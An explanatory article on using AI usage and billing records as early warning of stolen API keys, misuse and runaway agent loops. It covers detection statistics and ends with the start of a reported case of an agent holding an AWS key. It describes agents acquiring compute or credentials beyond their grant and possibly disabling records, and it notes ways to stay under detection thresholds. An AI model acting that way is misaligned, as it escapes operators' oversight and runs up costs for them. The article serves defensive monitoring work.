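# Usage and billing records as early warning of AI misuse and runaway agents

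## What do usage and billing records contain, and who can see them?

Companies that sell access to AI models log every use so that they can charge for it, and so do companies that rent out the computers on which models run. The usage record for a request to a model includes the customer, the time, the model, the amount of text sent and returned, and the price, but not the text itself. These records exist for billing, but they might also serve as a warning system. Somebody pays when a thief uses someone else's account, a faulty program repeats the same request all night, or an AI system obtains computing power that nobody gave it. It is much less clear whether anyone can spot this in the records soon enough to act.

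Accounting records helped reveal computer misuse long before modern AI. In August 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, looked into a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts for the laboratory's shared computers. Someone had incorrectly added a new user account without a billing address, so the accounting program could not balance its books, Stoll explained in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988). Soon afterwards the US government's National Computer Security Center reported that someone from the laboratory had tried to break into one of its computers. The laboratory deleted the account, then caught someone with a system manager's powers trying to alter the accounting records. Over the next ten months Stoll's group let the intruder in, printed his keystrokes, and watched him attack about 450 computers and get into more than 30. The trail led to West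 Germany. Stoll later wrote a book about the case, *The Cuckoo's Egg*.

A tiny billing error at Berkeley exposed a spy, but other details of the case are less encouraging. The intruder had been routing calls through the modems of a defence contractor in Virginia, whose telephone bills listed hundreds of short calls all over the United States. Those bills showed that the attacks had begun many months before Berkeley noticed anything, yet the contractor tightened access to its modems only after Stoll's group raised the matter. The intruder also switched off accounting wherever he could. Stoll noticed the error partly because it was so small. He told the Los Angeles Times in March 1989 (*U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*) that a $1,000 discrepancy would not have made him curious. By his account, police agencies took little interest until someone could put a figure on the loss.

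Useful questions about any such case are which signal came first, who saw it, how long after the start it came, and whether anyone acted. In 1986 the first signal came from billing and a curious person noticed it, but it came months after the attacks began, and the authorities were slow to act.

### Tokens, keys and agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and most providers charge by the token. Output tokens usually cost three to five times as much as input tokens, according to *Managing AI Token Costs from Direct Model Provider APIs* by the FinOps Foundation, an industry body for people who manage technology spending. An API (application programming interface) lets one program call another. To use a model this way, a customer opens an account with the provider and creates an API key, a secret string that the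 customer's program sends with each request. The provider charges each request to the key's account. Anyone who has the key can use it, so a thief who steals one can run up charges on the owner's account.

An agent is a program that lets a model work through a task in steps. At each step, the program sends the model the task and the full history so far. The model outputs a request for an action, such as a web search, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the history. Each step is a separate billed call, and the calls get bigger as the history grows.

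Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, and each new step resends the instructions and history so far. Over *n* steps the input comes to 5,000*n* + 1,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. That is 290,000 tokens for 20 steps and 20.9 million for 200 steps, so ten times as many steps use about 72 times as many input tokens. Providers discount repeated text stored in a cache by 50 to 90 percent, which makes the bill smaller, but it still grows faster than the number of steps. An agent can also start several sub-agents that work in parallel, each making its own calls.

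Microsoft notes in a post about TokenOps, a cost-control system, that one agent run can require hundreds of calls. No single call looks wrong, and because the provider bills by API key rather than by run, nobody can tell from the monthly bill which run inflated it.

### One record, field by field

The sample record in Anthropic's *Get Messages Usage Report* shows what a customer of the Claude models can download. Anthropic now recommends a newer interface for new integrations, but this older one is easier to read. The record's start and end timestamps cover one day, 1 August 2025.

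Four fields identify the caller. `api_key_id` identifies the API key but doesn't contain the secret key. `account_id` identifies a user, `service_account_id` an account that belongs to a program instead of a person, and `workspace_id` a subdivision of the customer's organisation. The `model` field names the model, here Claude Opus 5.5.

The sample then lists 1,500 `uncached_input_tokens`, meaning text the model processed afresh, and 200 `cache_read_input_tokens`, text Anthropic had kept from an earlier call. Both `cache_creation` counts, for new text stored for five minutes or for an hour, are zero. The sample also lists 500 `output_tokens` and, under `server_tool_use`, ten web searches.

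Most of the remaining fields describe how Anthropic handled the work. `context_window` separates requests of up to 200,000 tokens from larger ones, and `service_tier` and `speed` give the class of service. `inference_geo`, set to "global", refers to where the model runs, not the caller's location, which the record doesn't give.

That is enough to show a key switching to a far more expensive model, or its output growing tenfold overnight. But the record contains neither the prompts nor the answers, so it doesn't directly show what the work was for. It adds up all the calls in a time bucket (a day by default, an hour or a minute on request) without counting them, so 500 output tokens could be one long answer or fifty short ones. OpenAI's *Usage* reference does include a count of requests, but only as a total per bucket. Neither company's report gives the caller's network address or groups calls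 into agent runs. OpenAI can label traffic from its own Agents API, but everything else comes under "unlabeled", and OpenAI warns customers not to assume that unlabelled traffic came from direct calls.

Costs appear in a separate report, broken down only by day. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* page lists gaps in both reports that would matter to an auditor. Calls from the test page in Anthropic's console have no API key attached. Code execution appears in the cost report but not in the usage report. For organisations on the Claude Enterprise plan, the usage report omits ordinary text chats and much use of the coding tool Claude Code, while the cost report includes usage-based charges for them. Anthropic tells those customers that they can't reconcile the two reports. Checking recorded consumption against a list of approved jobs, roughly as the Berkeley accounting program did, requires complete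 records.

Some sessions of Anthropic's managed agents appear under a service account that the customer never created, and the same page explains where it comes from. The account is routine, although an unexplained account exposed the intruder in Stoll's case at Berkeley.

### Who sees what

The report a customer downloads summarizes the provider's records. The provider's request logs can record each call, with its exact time, any error and the network address it came from. Other companies involved also keep records, which overlap less than one might expect.

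| Party | What it can see | What it ordinarily misses |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Its own tokens, models, keys and costs; its own prompts and application logs | All other customers; in the summary reports, where a call came from |
| Model provider | Requests under every account: key, time, model, token counts, errors, network address and, unless a contract limits it, the text | What the customer does with the answers; who stands behind a reseller's account |
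| Cloud platform that resells the model | Which identity in the customer's cloud account made the call, next to that account's other computing | Calls that the customer sends straight to a model provider or to another cloud |
| Proxy or routing service | Each request that passes through it, across providers, with any labels the customer attaches | Requests that bypass it; which requests form one agent run, unless the agent adds a run label |
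| Compute provider | Processor hours, storage and network traffic for each account | Tokens, prompts and the purpose of the computation |
| Payment processor | Payer, card, merchant, amount and date | Models, tokens and keys |

In practice, customers often see less than their row in the table suggests. Developers can open an account with a model provider on a credit card in minutes, and the FinOps Foundation reports that companies commonly discover teams paying providers with personal or team cards that the finance department can't see. A company can't monitor these accounts until it discovers them. For accounts it does know about, the invoice breaks usage down by key, project or workspace at most.

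On cloud platforms, what gets recorded depends heavily on settings. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from several developers through a service called Bedrock, and its logging system, CloudTrail, can record who called a model. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, the records show whether a request came from the account's owner, temporary credentials or another AWS service, which is what an investigator would most want to know. However, CloudTrail doesn't log data events, a high-volume class of activity, by default. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains that the older Bedrock endpoint treats a model call as a management event, which CloudTrail records at no extra charge, while a newer endpoint treats the same call as a data event. A customer that switches to the newer endpoint without changing its settings may lose the log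 of its own model calls, probably without noticing until it needs it.

Routing services can make usage harder to trace for both customers and model providers. In a September 2026 survey that the FinOps Foundation cites, 86 percent of respondents were using or evaluating one. Services that resell access bill the customer in prepaid credits or on a single invoice, which can hide which models accounted for the cost, and the provider may see only the reseller's account. A router that a company runs itself is much more helpful because it can attach the user, application and team to every request.

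Some business customers negotiate a zero-data-retention contract, under which the provider agrees not to store their prompts or the model's answers once it has returned them, usually with exceptions for legal duties and misuse. An automatic check can still read the text as it passes through, but an investigator who looks a week later will generally find none. The provider keeps the usage record because it still has to send a bill, so for these customers the billing facts may be most of what anyone can review later.

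Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without an account with a model provider or a charge per token. If the operator rents machines, the compute provider's bill lists processor hours, storage and networking, but not tokens. The operator can count tokens itself, but one with something to hide has no reason to share the count. If the operator owns the machines, no compute provider has usage records either.

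### How late the records arrive

Customers can see usage soonest in their own logs. Each model response comes with a token count, so the calling program, or a gateway the customer has placed between it and the provider, can record usage within seconds.

Reports from the provider take minutes. Anthropic puts the usual delay at five minutes after a request finishes, occasionally longer, and lets customers check once a minute. CloudTrail also takes about five minutes on average, with no guarantee, according to AWS documentation quoted in a support-forum answer, *Why does CloudTrail take 10-15 minutes to log IAM user ConsoleLogin failures*. (As the title suggests, the person asking had waited longer.)

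Cost data arrives later than token counts. Actual costs usually show up within a day but sometimes take more than 24 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. To act sooner, Google estimates costs from list prices and ignores discounts. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced alerts based on such early signals and spending caps that take effect within minutes. Caps on Google's Gemini models take effect after about ten minutes, according to its *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, and customers pay for whatever they use in the meantime.

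AWS is slower. It says it refreshes its budget tool up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. Its Cost Anomaly Detection tool, which automatically looks for unusual spending, also runs about three times a day, and AWS warns that an anomaly can take up to 24 hours to surface. The tool needs ten days of history before it can detect anomalies in a service the customer has just started using. It also doesn't monitor models from other companies, such as Claude on Bedrock, so it won't detect a thief who breaks into a cloud account and runs up a bill on Claude. AWS tells customers to set a budget for those charges instead.

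Some records aren't meant for quick reactions. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Analytics API reference guide* describes user activity figures that Anthropic compiles the morning after the activity and releases three days later, when they are roughly three and a half to four and a half days old. Invoices typically come once a month.

If a thief or a stuck agent spends $500 an hour, the loss is about $83 after ten minutes, $12,000 after a day, and $360,000 by the end of a 30-day billing period.

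### What counts as early

People who watch these records may be looking for three different things. The first is misuse by people, which includes stolen keys, resale of access, mass copying of a model's answers, and harmful projects run from ordinary paying accounts. The people responsible usually have a motive to make their usage look normal. The second is faults in agents, which nobody is hiding and which the person paying the bill badly wants to know about. The third and least familiar is unauthorised acquisition by agents, in which an agent obtains computing power, credentials or access that its operator never granted. There may be no human wrongdoer, a stranger may be billed, and an agent with enough access could switch the records off, as the Berkeley intruder did.

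A warning is early only if it leaves time to prevent harm. The time between the start of the activity and the harm must be longer than three delays combined: the wait for the record to appear, the time until a person or program notices something odd in it, and the time it takes to respond, for example by cancelling a key. The same record can therefore be early enough to prevent one kind of harm but too late for another. Financial losses build up hour by hour, so even a slow alarm can prevent further losses. Copying a file of passwords can take less than a minute, so a report that arrives five minutes later can't prevent it.

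By the time Stoll noticed the 75-cent discrepancy, the intruder had already entered some computers. One of them controlled a medical experiment in real time, and Stoll thought a patient might have been severely injured if the laboratory hadn't caught the intruder when it did.

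## How do usage records become an alarm, and how often is the alarm false?

Model usage has no correct total to check against, unlike Stoll's accounts, where a gap of 75 cents was enough to show that something was wrong. If an account uses two million tokens one day and six million the next, someone may have stolen access to it, or the company that owns it may have launched a product. A monitoring program therefore has to compare each new figure with an expected one, and detection methods differ mainly in where they get the expected figure.

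Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) proposed detecting break-ins automatically by looking for abnormal activity in a computer's logs. The system would keep a profile of each user, based on counts of events, the time between events and the resources consumed, and compare new activity with it. For an AI model, the equivalents are calls, the time between calls, and tokens. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) distinguishes this approach, anomaly detection, from signature detection, in which somebody decides in advance which patterns are bad. Anomaly detection can find attacks that nobody has seen before, but most of its problems arise because unusual activity is often harmless.

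### Fixed limits

The simplest alarm goes off when usage exceeds a set number. Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, publishes a detection rule of this kind for customers of AWS's Bedrock service, called *Potential Abuse of Resources by High Token Count and Large Response Sizes*. Every ten minutes, the rule searches the past hour's logs for users who made more than ten calls, sent at least one prompt of more than 5,000 tokens, and received replies averaging more than 500 tokens. It uses only the user's identity and the token counts.

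The rule then computes a risk score by multiplying three numbers: the largest prompt divided by 1,000, the number of calls, and the average reply divided by 500. It keeps users who score above 10, but this filter removes no one, because anyone who meets the three conditions already scores above 55. The score is still useful for putting the heaviest users at the top of the list.

These limits are low for an agent. The agent described earlier starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and adds 1,000 at each step. It passes the prompt limit on its second call and the call limit on its eleventh, so if its replies are long enough, it can set off the alarm within minutes while working as its owner intended. A thief who keeps every prompt under 5,000 tokens never sets it off, however much he spends. Elastic gives no false-alarm rate for the rule, but it tells investigators to check whether the user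 has a business reason for the heavy use.

People who know about a limit can stay under it. *Statistical Fraud Detection*, a review by Bolton and Hand (2002), gives the example of American banks, which must report currency transactions of more than $10,000. Money launderers responded by splitting large sums into smaller deposits at different banks.

Still, a fixed limit needs no history, so it works from an account's first day. It also suits a customer who knows how much a program should use. Security staff can also apply fixed rules to summaries instead of single events. *NADIR*, by Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes an early system that compared weekly profiles of each user, and of the whole network, with rules written by experts.

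### A baseline for each account

A limit that suits one account may be useless for another, so the next step is to compare each account with its own past. Phone companies had good reason to do this in the 1990s, because mobile phones broadcast two identifying numbers unencrypted. A thief with fairly cheap equipment could copy the numbers into another phone and make calls that the network billed to the original customer. *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997), which studied four months of call records from the New York area, calls this superimposition fraud because the thief's use is added to the owner's. Someone who uses a stolen API key likewise adds their use to the owner's account.

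Fawcett and Provost had little success judging calls one at a time. A call from Brooklyn is ordinary for someone who lives there but odd for someone who lives in Boston, and honest customers occasionally make odd calls too. So they added up each account's calls by day and compared each day with 30 earlier days that were free of fraud. Suppose a customer averages five minutes of night-time calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of two minutes. A night with 15 minutes of such calls is (15 − 5)/2 = 5 standard deviations above the average.

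To choose what to measure, the researchers had a program search the records of defrauded accounts for kinds of call that tended to accompany fraud. A simple classifier then combined the eleven most useful measures into one alarm. The researchers compared this alarm with other methods on test sets of 5,000 account-days (one account on one day), assigning a cost of $5 to each false alarm and 40 cents to each minute of missed fraud.

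| Alarm | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | $18,111 |
| Overlapping calls, or calls too far apart for one traveller | 82% | $17,578 |
| Unusual total usage | 88% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen hand-built methods combined | 90% | $6,557 |
| Eleven automatically chosen scores combined | 92% | $5,403 |

The alarm on total usage takes no account of where, when or whom the customer called, yet it achieved 88 percent of the saving that the best of these systems did, which is encouraging for anyone who has only billing records. But two things make this result look better than it should. Fraud made up 20 percent of the test days, far more than a model provider should expect among its accounts. Fawcett and Provost also point out that false alarms on volume annoy the best customers, so the real cost of a mistake may be much more than $5.

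Alarms based on overlapping calls were accurate, but the test still did badly because on many days of fraud the thief and the owner never called at conflicting times. The test is even weaker for API keys, since a single key often serves many machines at once and overlapping calls are normal.

A baseline also has to change as the customer's usage does, so a patient thief can avoid detection by increasing usage slowly. At 1 percent a day, usage doubles in 70 days, and a baseline that follows recent use rises with it. Axelsson lists this as a standard problem of anomaly detection, since an attacker can train the system to treat his activity as normal. Bolton and Hand mention a partial remedy from telecom research, which is to leave very suspicious readings out when updating the baseline. This helps against sudden theft but does little against such a gradual increase.

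### Comparison with similar accounts

A new account has no history to show what its normal use looks like. For such cases, Bolton and Hand describe using the behaviour of similar customers. For example, people with their first credit card usually start cautiously, so one who immediately makes many purchases is worth checking. A model provider could similarly compare a week-old account with other week-old accounts on the same plan.

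Comparing an account with its peers also helps when everyone's usage changes at once. If a new model writes answers twice as long, output tokens may double across thousands of accounts in a day, and each of those accounts will look abnormal against its own history but normal against its peers. Choosing the peers is difficult. Two companies of the same size and on the same plan may use a model for different things, and usage in a group broad enough to include both will vary so much that a lot of odd behaviour will go unflagged.

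### Detecting a small but lasting rise

A limit on each hour's usage ignores the hours before it. One slightly busy hour means little, but ten in a row probably mean something. The cumulative sum, a standard method for noticing when a manufacturing process has drifted, adds up the small excesses:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − mean − k)

Here x(t) is usage in hour t, and "mean" is the account's normal hourly usage. The allowance k is subtracted every hour so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. Taking the maximum with zero keeps S from going negative, so a quiet week can't hide a later excess. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a chosen limit, h.

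Suppose an account averages 100,000 tokens an hour with a standard deviation of 20,000. Let k be half a standard deviation (10,000 tokens) and the limit h be five standard deviations (100,000 tokens). Under normal use, the sum tends to fall by 10,000 tokens an hour, so it keeps returning to zero. If a thief starts using an extra 20,000 tokens an hour, the sum rises by 10,000 an hour on average and reaches h after about ten hours.

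Another alarm goes off whenever usage in a single hour exceeds 160,000 tokens, which is three standard deviations above normal (a "three-sigma" threshold). While the thief is active, usage averages 120,000 tokens an hour and exceeds 160,000 in only about 2.3 percent of hours, so the alarm takes an average of 44 hours to go off.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives exact values for both methods. If each observation represents one hour, the average waits are as follows.

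| Lasting change, in standard deviations | Three-sigma threshold | Cumulative sum | Cumulative sum with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (so any alarm is false) | 370 hours | 465 hours | 430 hours |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

JMP, a maker of statistics software, publishes almost the same figures for a rise of one standard deviation, 43.96 for the threshold and 10.4 for the cumulative sum. These versions of both methods sound an alarm for falls as well as rises. If they sound only for rises, false alarms come half as often, about once in 741 hours for the threshold and once in 931 for the cumulative sum, and the time taken to detect a real rise barely changes.

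The threshold detects a jump of three standard deviations slightly faster than the cumulative sum does, so many factories run both. A thief who spends everything he can on the first night will set off either one, but the cumulative sum is better at catching a thief who takes a little at a time.

The chapter also works through a simulated series in which the mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh observation. None of the next eight observations crosses the three-sigma line. The cumulative sum, in standard deviations, goes 1.6, 3.0, 4.3, 5.0 (rounded up from just below the limit of five) and 5.9, so it triggers the alarm at the fifth observation after the change. The sum was last at zero at the first observation, well before the change, so an investigator who used the last zero to date the start of a theft would here place it too early.

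The head start in the last column means the sum begins at h/2 instead of zero. Quality engineers do this when they restart a machine after a repair, in case the repair didn't work. It would suit a customer who has just replaced a stolen key and wants to know quickly whether the thief has the new one too.

Whoever uses the method has to choose k and h. For a given rate of false alarms, setting k to half the size of the rise one wants to catch detects it fastest, according to Bourazas's (2026) *Statistical Process Control* lecture slides. A smaller k suits smaller rises but slows the detection of large ones.

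Raising h makes false alarms much rarer and true alarms somewhat later. If k is half a standard deviation, a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives an average time between false alarms of 2(eᵇ − b − 1) hours, where b is h + 1.166 and h is in standard deviations. The average delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation is 2(b − 1 + e⁻ᵇ) hours. With h = 5, the time between false alarms is about 938 hours and the delay is about 10 hours, both close to the exact values. With h = 10, they are about 141,000 hours (16 years) and 20 hours. Doubling h from 5 to 10 therefore roughly doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 150 times rarer.

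All these numbers assume that each hour's usage is independent of the hour before and follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known mean and standard deviation. Real usage doesn't meet these assumptions. Under a normal distribution, one hour in 741 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, the share could be as high as one in ten. Busy hours also come in runs, because a large job takes several hours, and a run raises a cumulative sum just as a theft would. A provider can only learn its true false-alarm rate by measuring it on its own past records.

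### Linked accounts

Someone who controls hundreds of accounts can keep usage on each one close to normal. Telecom investigators dealt with this through link analysis, which connects accounts by what they have in common. Bolton and Hand report that after a phone company disconnected an account for fraud, the fraudster would often call the same numbers from another account. AI accounts might share a payment card, a network address, or a pattern of sending requests of the same sizes at the same times.

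Linking accounts helps partly because small excesses add up faster than random variation does. Suppose 400 accounts each use an extra tenth of a standard deviation per hour, which is far too little to notice in any one account. If the accounts vary independently and by similar amounts, their combined usage rises by 40 individual standard deviations (400 × 0.1), while the standard deviation of the total is only 20 (the square root of 400). The total is therefore two of its own standard deviations above normal, and a cumulative sum detects that in about four hours.

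The calculation assumes the investigator already knows which 400 accounts to add together. If half of them are unconnected customers, the rise is only one standard deviation and the wait is ten hours. Honest accounts also share features. For example, employees of one company may all appear to come from a single network address.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from accounts that investigators have labelled harmful or harmless, by finding the combination of features that best separates the two groups. Bolton and Hand call such methods supervised, and note that they need confident labels for both kinds of account and can only detect types of fraud that have occurred before. For credit card fraud the labels come fairly quickly, since customers complain about charges they didn't make. For money laundering it can take years to establish that a transfer was part of a scheme. Stolen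 AI accounts are probably more like credit card fraud in this respect, and covert misuse by paying customers more like laundering.

Training data can mislead a classifier when a company's response to fraud changes the records. In Fawcett and Provost's phone records, a few strange values, such as a cell-site number of zero, seemed to be excellent signs of fraud because crediting a customer for fraudulent calls sometimes overwrote those fields. A classifier trained on the raw data would have learned to recognise refunds, which come too late to be a warning. The same could happen with a model provider's data if suspending an account changes its records.

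Accuracy is also a poor way to judge a classifier when harm is rare. Bolton and Hand observe that if one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, a program that labels every transaction legitimate is wrong only 0.1 percent of the time. They suggest fixing the number of cases at what investigators can examine, then trying to find as much fraud as possible within that number. The classifier gives every account a suspicion score, and investigators start with the highest.

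### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and 100 of them are harmful. Its detector flags 90 percent of the harmful accounts and 1 percent of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 90 harmful accounts and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Let b be the base rate, the share of accounts that are harmful; d the detection rate; and f the false-positive rate, the share of harmless accounts that set off the alarm. The share of alarms that are correct, called the precision, is

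precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Half the alarms are correct when the two terms in the denominator, true alarms and false alarms, are equal. Here that requires a false-positive rate of 0.009 percent, or about one false alarm per 11,000 harmless accounts.

| False-positive rate | Harmful accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
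| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Raising the detection rate barely improves precision. If the detector found all 100 harmful accounts but still flagged 1 percent of the others, precision would rise from 0.9 to 1.0 percent.

The figure of 100 in a million is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Bolton and Hand cite an estimate from 2000 that 4 in 10,000 active credit card accounts were fraudulent in a given month, which is four times the assumed rate. At that rate, about 3.5 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

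Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection, using the example of a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each. Even a detector that catches every trace needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it catches a more realistic 70 percent of traces at the same false-positive rate, only 58 percent of its alarms are right.

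Allowing half of all warnings to be false is also generous, because staff may start to ignore the alarm, which would reduce its detection rate to zero. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, but studies of people who run power stations and paper mills suggested that most lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

A false-positive rate also needs a time period. If the detector checks every account every hour, a million accounts get 720 million checks in 30 days. The three-sigma threshold, which gives one false alarm per 741 hours for a single account, would produce about 970,000 false alarms a month across all of them.

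The cumulative sum can do far better in theory. With h = 14, it would produce about 93 false alarms a month across the million accounts. If 100 accounts a month became harmful through a lasting rise of one standard deviation, and the alarm found nearly all of them, about half of all alarms would be correct. The average delay would be 28 hours. A threshold on single hours would have to be 5.15 standard deviations to match that false-alarm rate, and it would then take nearly seven years on average to detect the same rise. These figures again assume that hourly values are independent and normally distributed, so 93 false alarms a month is not a realistic estimate, but the comparison shows how much a method gains by combining evidence over time.

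False alarms are much easier for a customer to handle than for the provider. Under the same assumptions, a company with 50 API keys that sets h at 10 would get one about every four months. If thefts are rare, most of its alarms might still be false, but someone can easily look into three a year. The customer also knows what it launched this week, while the provider has to guess.

### Why AI usage is hard to baseline

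Scheduled work is one reason that usage of AI models departs from the bell curve. An account that is idle except for one hour each night, when it processes a million tokens, has a mean of about 42,000 tokens an hour and a standard deviation of about 200,000. The nightly job is 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, so it sets off a three-sigma alarm every night. A cumulative sum with h = 5 stays just below its limit, because the job adds only 4.3. If the company's data grows and the job takes two hours, both alarms go off every night.

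Comparing usage at 2 a.m. with usage at the same hour on previous nights solves this problem. But the provider then needs several weeks of history to know what is normal for 2 a.m. on a Monday, and the alarm will go off again if the customer moves the job to 3 a.m.

When a few customers account for much of the traffic, ranking accounts by tokens mostly identifies the largest customers. Their ordinary variation may also be larger than anything a thief would add. If a company's hourly usage has a standard deviation of 50 million tokens, a thief who uses five million an hour raises it by only a tenth of a standard deviation, though the same amount would stand out on a student's account.

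Time of day used to be one of the better clues to misuse, but agents have weakened it. In Fawcett and Provost's study, the best single measure was a sudden appearance of evening calls on accounts that didn't normally have them, which reached 89 percent accuracy on its own. People sleep, so their phone use has a daily rhythm. An agent can run all night, and a developer who starts using one may go from office hours to round-the-clock use in a day. Elastic's instructions recommend checking the time of day only for human users, not programs.

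Even a steady workload may not produce steady records, because identical agent runs can vary greatly in cost. Customers also switch between models with different token counts and prices, so a baseline in dollars can jump when the work hasn't changed.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised related objections to anomaly detection in general in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why network operators used so few of the many anomaly detectors researchers had published. Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising activity similar to its training examples than at finding new kinds of activity, which anomaly detection requires. Mistakes also do more harm than in a task like recommending books, because every false intrusion alarm takes up an analyst's time. In addition, normal network traffic varies enormously, and researchers had little realistic data to test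 on.

Their most telling objection for usage records is what they call the semantic gap. A detector reports that something is unusual, but the analyst needs to know whether it is harmful and what to do. The analyst can't tell either from an alert like "Output tokens on this key are four standard deviations above normal." Each alert has to be investigated, and a provider with thousands a day may have too many to investigate.

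Outsiders also have trouble judging how well a company's own detector works. Bolton and Hand observe that fraud researchers seldom share data or describe their methods in detail, since criminals could use the information to avoid detection. Model providers have the same reason to withhold their data and methods.

### A cheap second check

The usual reply to these objections is that most of the first alarms can be false if an inexpensive second check can sort through them. In the example above, the first detector reduces a million accounts to 10,089. Suppose an automatic second check passes on 90 percent of the harmful accounts and 1 percent of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 harmful accounts and about 100 harmless ones, which raises precision from 0.9 percent to 45 percent. If a person needs ten minutes per case, reviewing them takes about 30 hours instead of 1,700. However, the two checks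 together miss 19 of the 100 harmful accounts, while the first alone misses ten.

Adding a second check works only if it fails for different reasons from the first. A large customer who launches a new product will have unusual token counts, costs and numbers of calls, so checking these one after another adds very little. If the harmless accounts flagged by the first check are ten times as likely to be flagged by the second, about 1,000 of them will trigger the alarm and precision will be only 7.5 percent.

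Better second checks use other facts, such as whether the calls came from a new network address, whether the payment card changed last week, and whether the job is on the customer's own list of approved jobs. Elastic tells its investigators to check other alerts on the same user from the past 48 hours, then the prompts and replies from the past 24. Reading the text is often the most informative step, but it goes beyond usage records into content monitoring, and under a zero-data-retention contract the text may no longer be available.

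A defender can also get more evidence by waiting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times, because acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. The drawback for early warning is that the harm may continue while the defender waits.

An accurate second check can let the provider detect a rise sooner without adding false alarms. With h = 14, the cumulative sum took 28 hours to detect a one-standard-deviation rise among a million accounts. With h = 5, it would take ten hours but produce about 770,000 false alarms a month. To bring that back down to 93 a month, the provider would need an automatic check that lets through only about one false alarm in 8,000. Rechecking the token counts won't achieve that, but a match with a card or network address from a known theft sometimes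 might.

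## Can spending records catch an agent stuck in a loop?

A looping agent, one that repeats steps without making progress, should be easier to find in usage records than a thief, because nobody tries to disguise it and its owner can look up the job it was given. In the best-documented case, though, the owner noticed only when charges appeared on a credit card.

### How loops start

The simplest loop starts with a tool that fails. An agent queries a database, gets an error and sends the same query again. Retrying is sensible if the database was only busy, but it won't help if the record is corrupt. *Runaway Tool Loops*, a page by PolicyLayer, which sells limits for agents, calls this a retry storm. It also describes a loop without errors, in which the goal is so vague that no result ever counts as finishing.

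Two agents can also keep each other in a loop while both follow their instructions. For example, one writes a report, the other asks for changes, and every revision gives the reviewer something new to criticise. Galileo Research (2026), summarising a set of tests on agents, lists a pair that talked to each other for about an hour.

A hook is a command that runs automatically after an event, such as a change to a file. If the hook starts an agent and the agent saves a file, the save triggers the hook again. Each cycle may be a short, ordinary-sized session that never reaches a limit on session length.

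Agents that start other agents can multiply quickly. If one agent starts three sub-agents and each of those starts three more, five rounds produce 364 agents, including the first. They work in parallel, so they can spend a lot before the first usage report arrives.

### Why the cost speeds up, and what caching hides

An agent resends its history at every turn, so the cost of a loop grows faster than the number of turns. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per turn uses about 3 million input tokens over 50 turns and about 164 million over 400.

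Prompt caching, the discount on repeated text, makes this much cheaper. When Bai, Huang and colleagues ran the experiments in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5 and $0.125 per million cached ones. The table applies those prices to the example, leaving out output tokens and assuming that the cache always works.

| Turns | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
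|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.95 million | $3.69 | $0.49 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $13.63 | $1.60 |
| 200 | 41.8 million | $52.25 | $5.68 |
| 400 | 163.6 million | $204.50 | $21.36 |

Caching reduces the cost of a looping agent more than that of most programs, because each call begins with the same history as the last and the calls usually come fast enough that the stored copy doesn't expire. An alarm set at $20 would go off at turn 123 without caching and at turn 387 with it. The owner loses $20 either way, so the delay matters mainly because of what the agent does in the extra 264 turns, such as sending emails or changing records. An alarm based on the number of tokens, including cached ones, avoids this delay because caching changes only their price.

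Each turn costs more than the last until the history nears the limit on how much text the model can read at once. Agent software commonly shortens the history at that point, and from then on each turn costs about the same. In the example, the agent makes its first request of more than 200,000 tokens at turn 97. Anthropic's usage report counts requests above that size separately, so a customer whose agent has never made one could treat the first as a warning.

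Bai and colleagues also followed one coding run step by step. The cost of rereading the history rose steadily, and the jumps came when the agent opened a file, ran tests or otherwise brought in something new. A loop that keeps getting the same short error would probably have a smoother cost curve than real work, so an alarm that looks for sudden jumps could miss it.

### What happened in the reported cases

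On 9 May 2026 an agent opened a request on the website of DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet engineering. It asked the administrators to register it so that it could index the network, and mentioned that its owner had given it an AWS key. Four days later, the network engineer Lan Tian published a first-hand account, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026).

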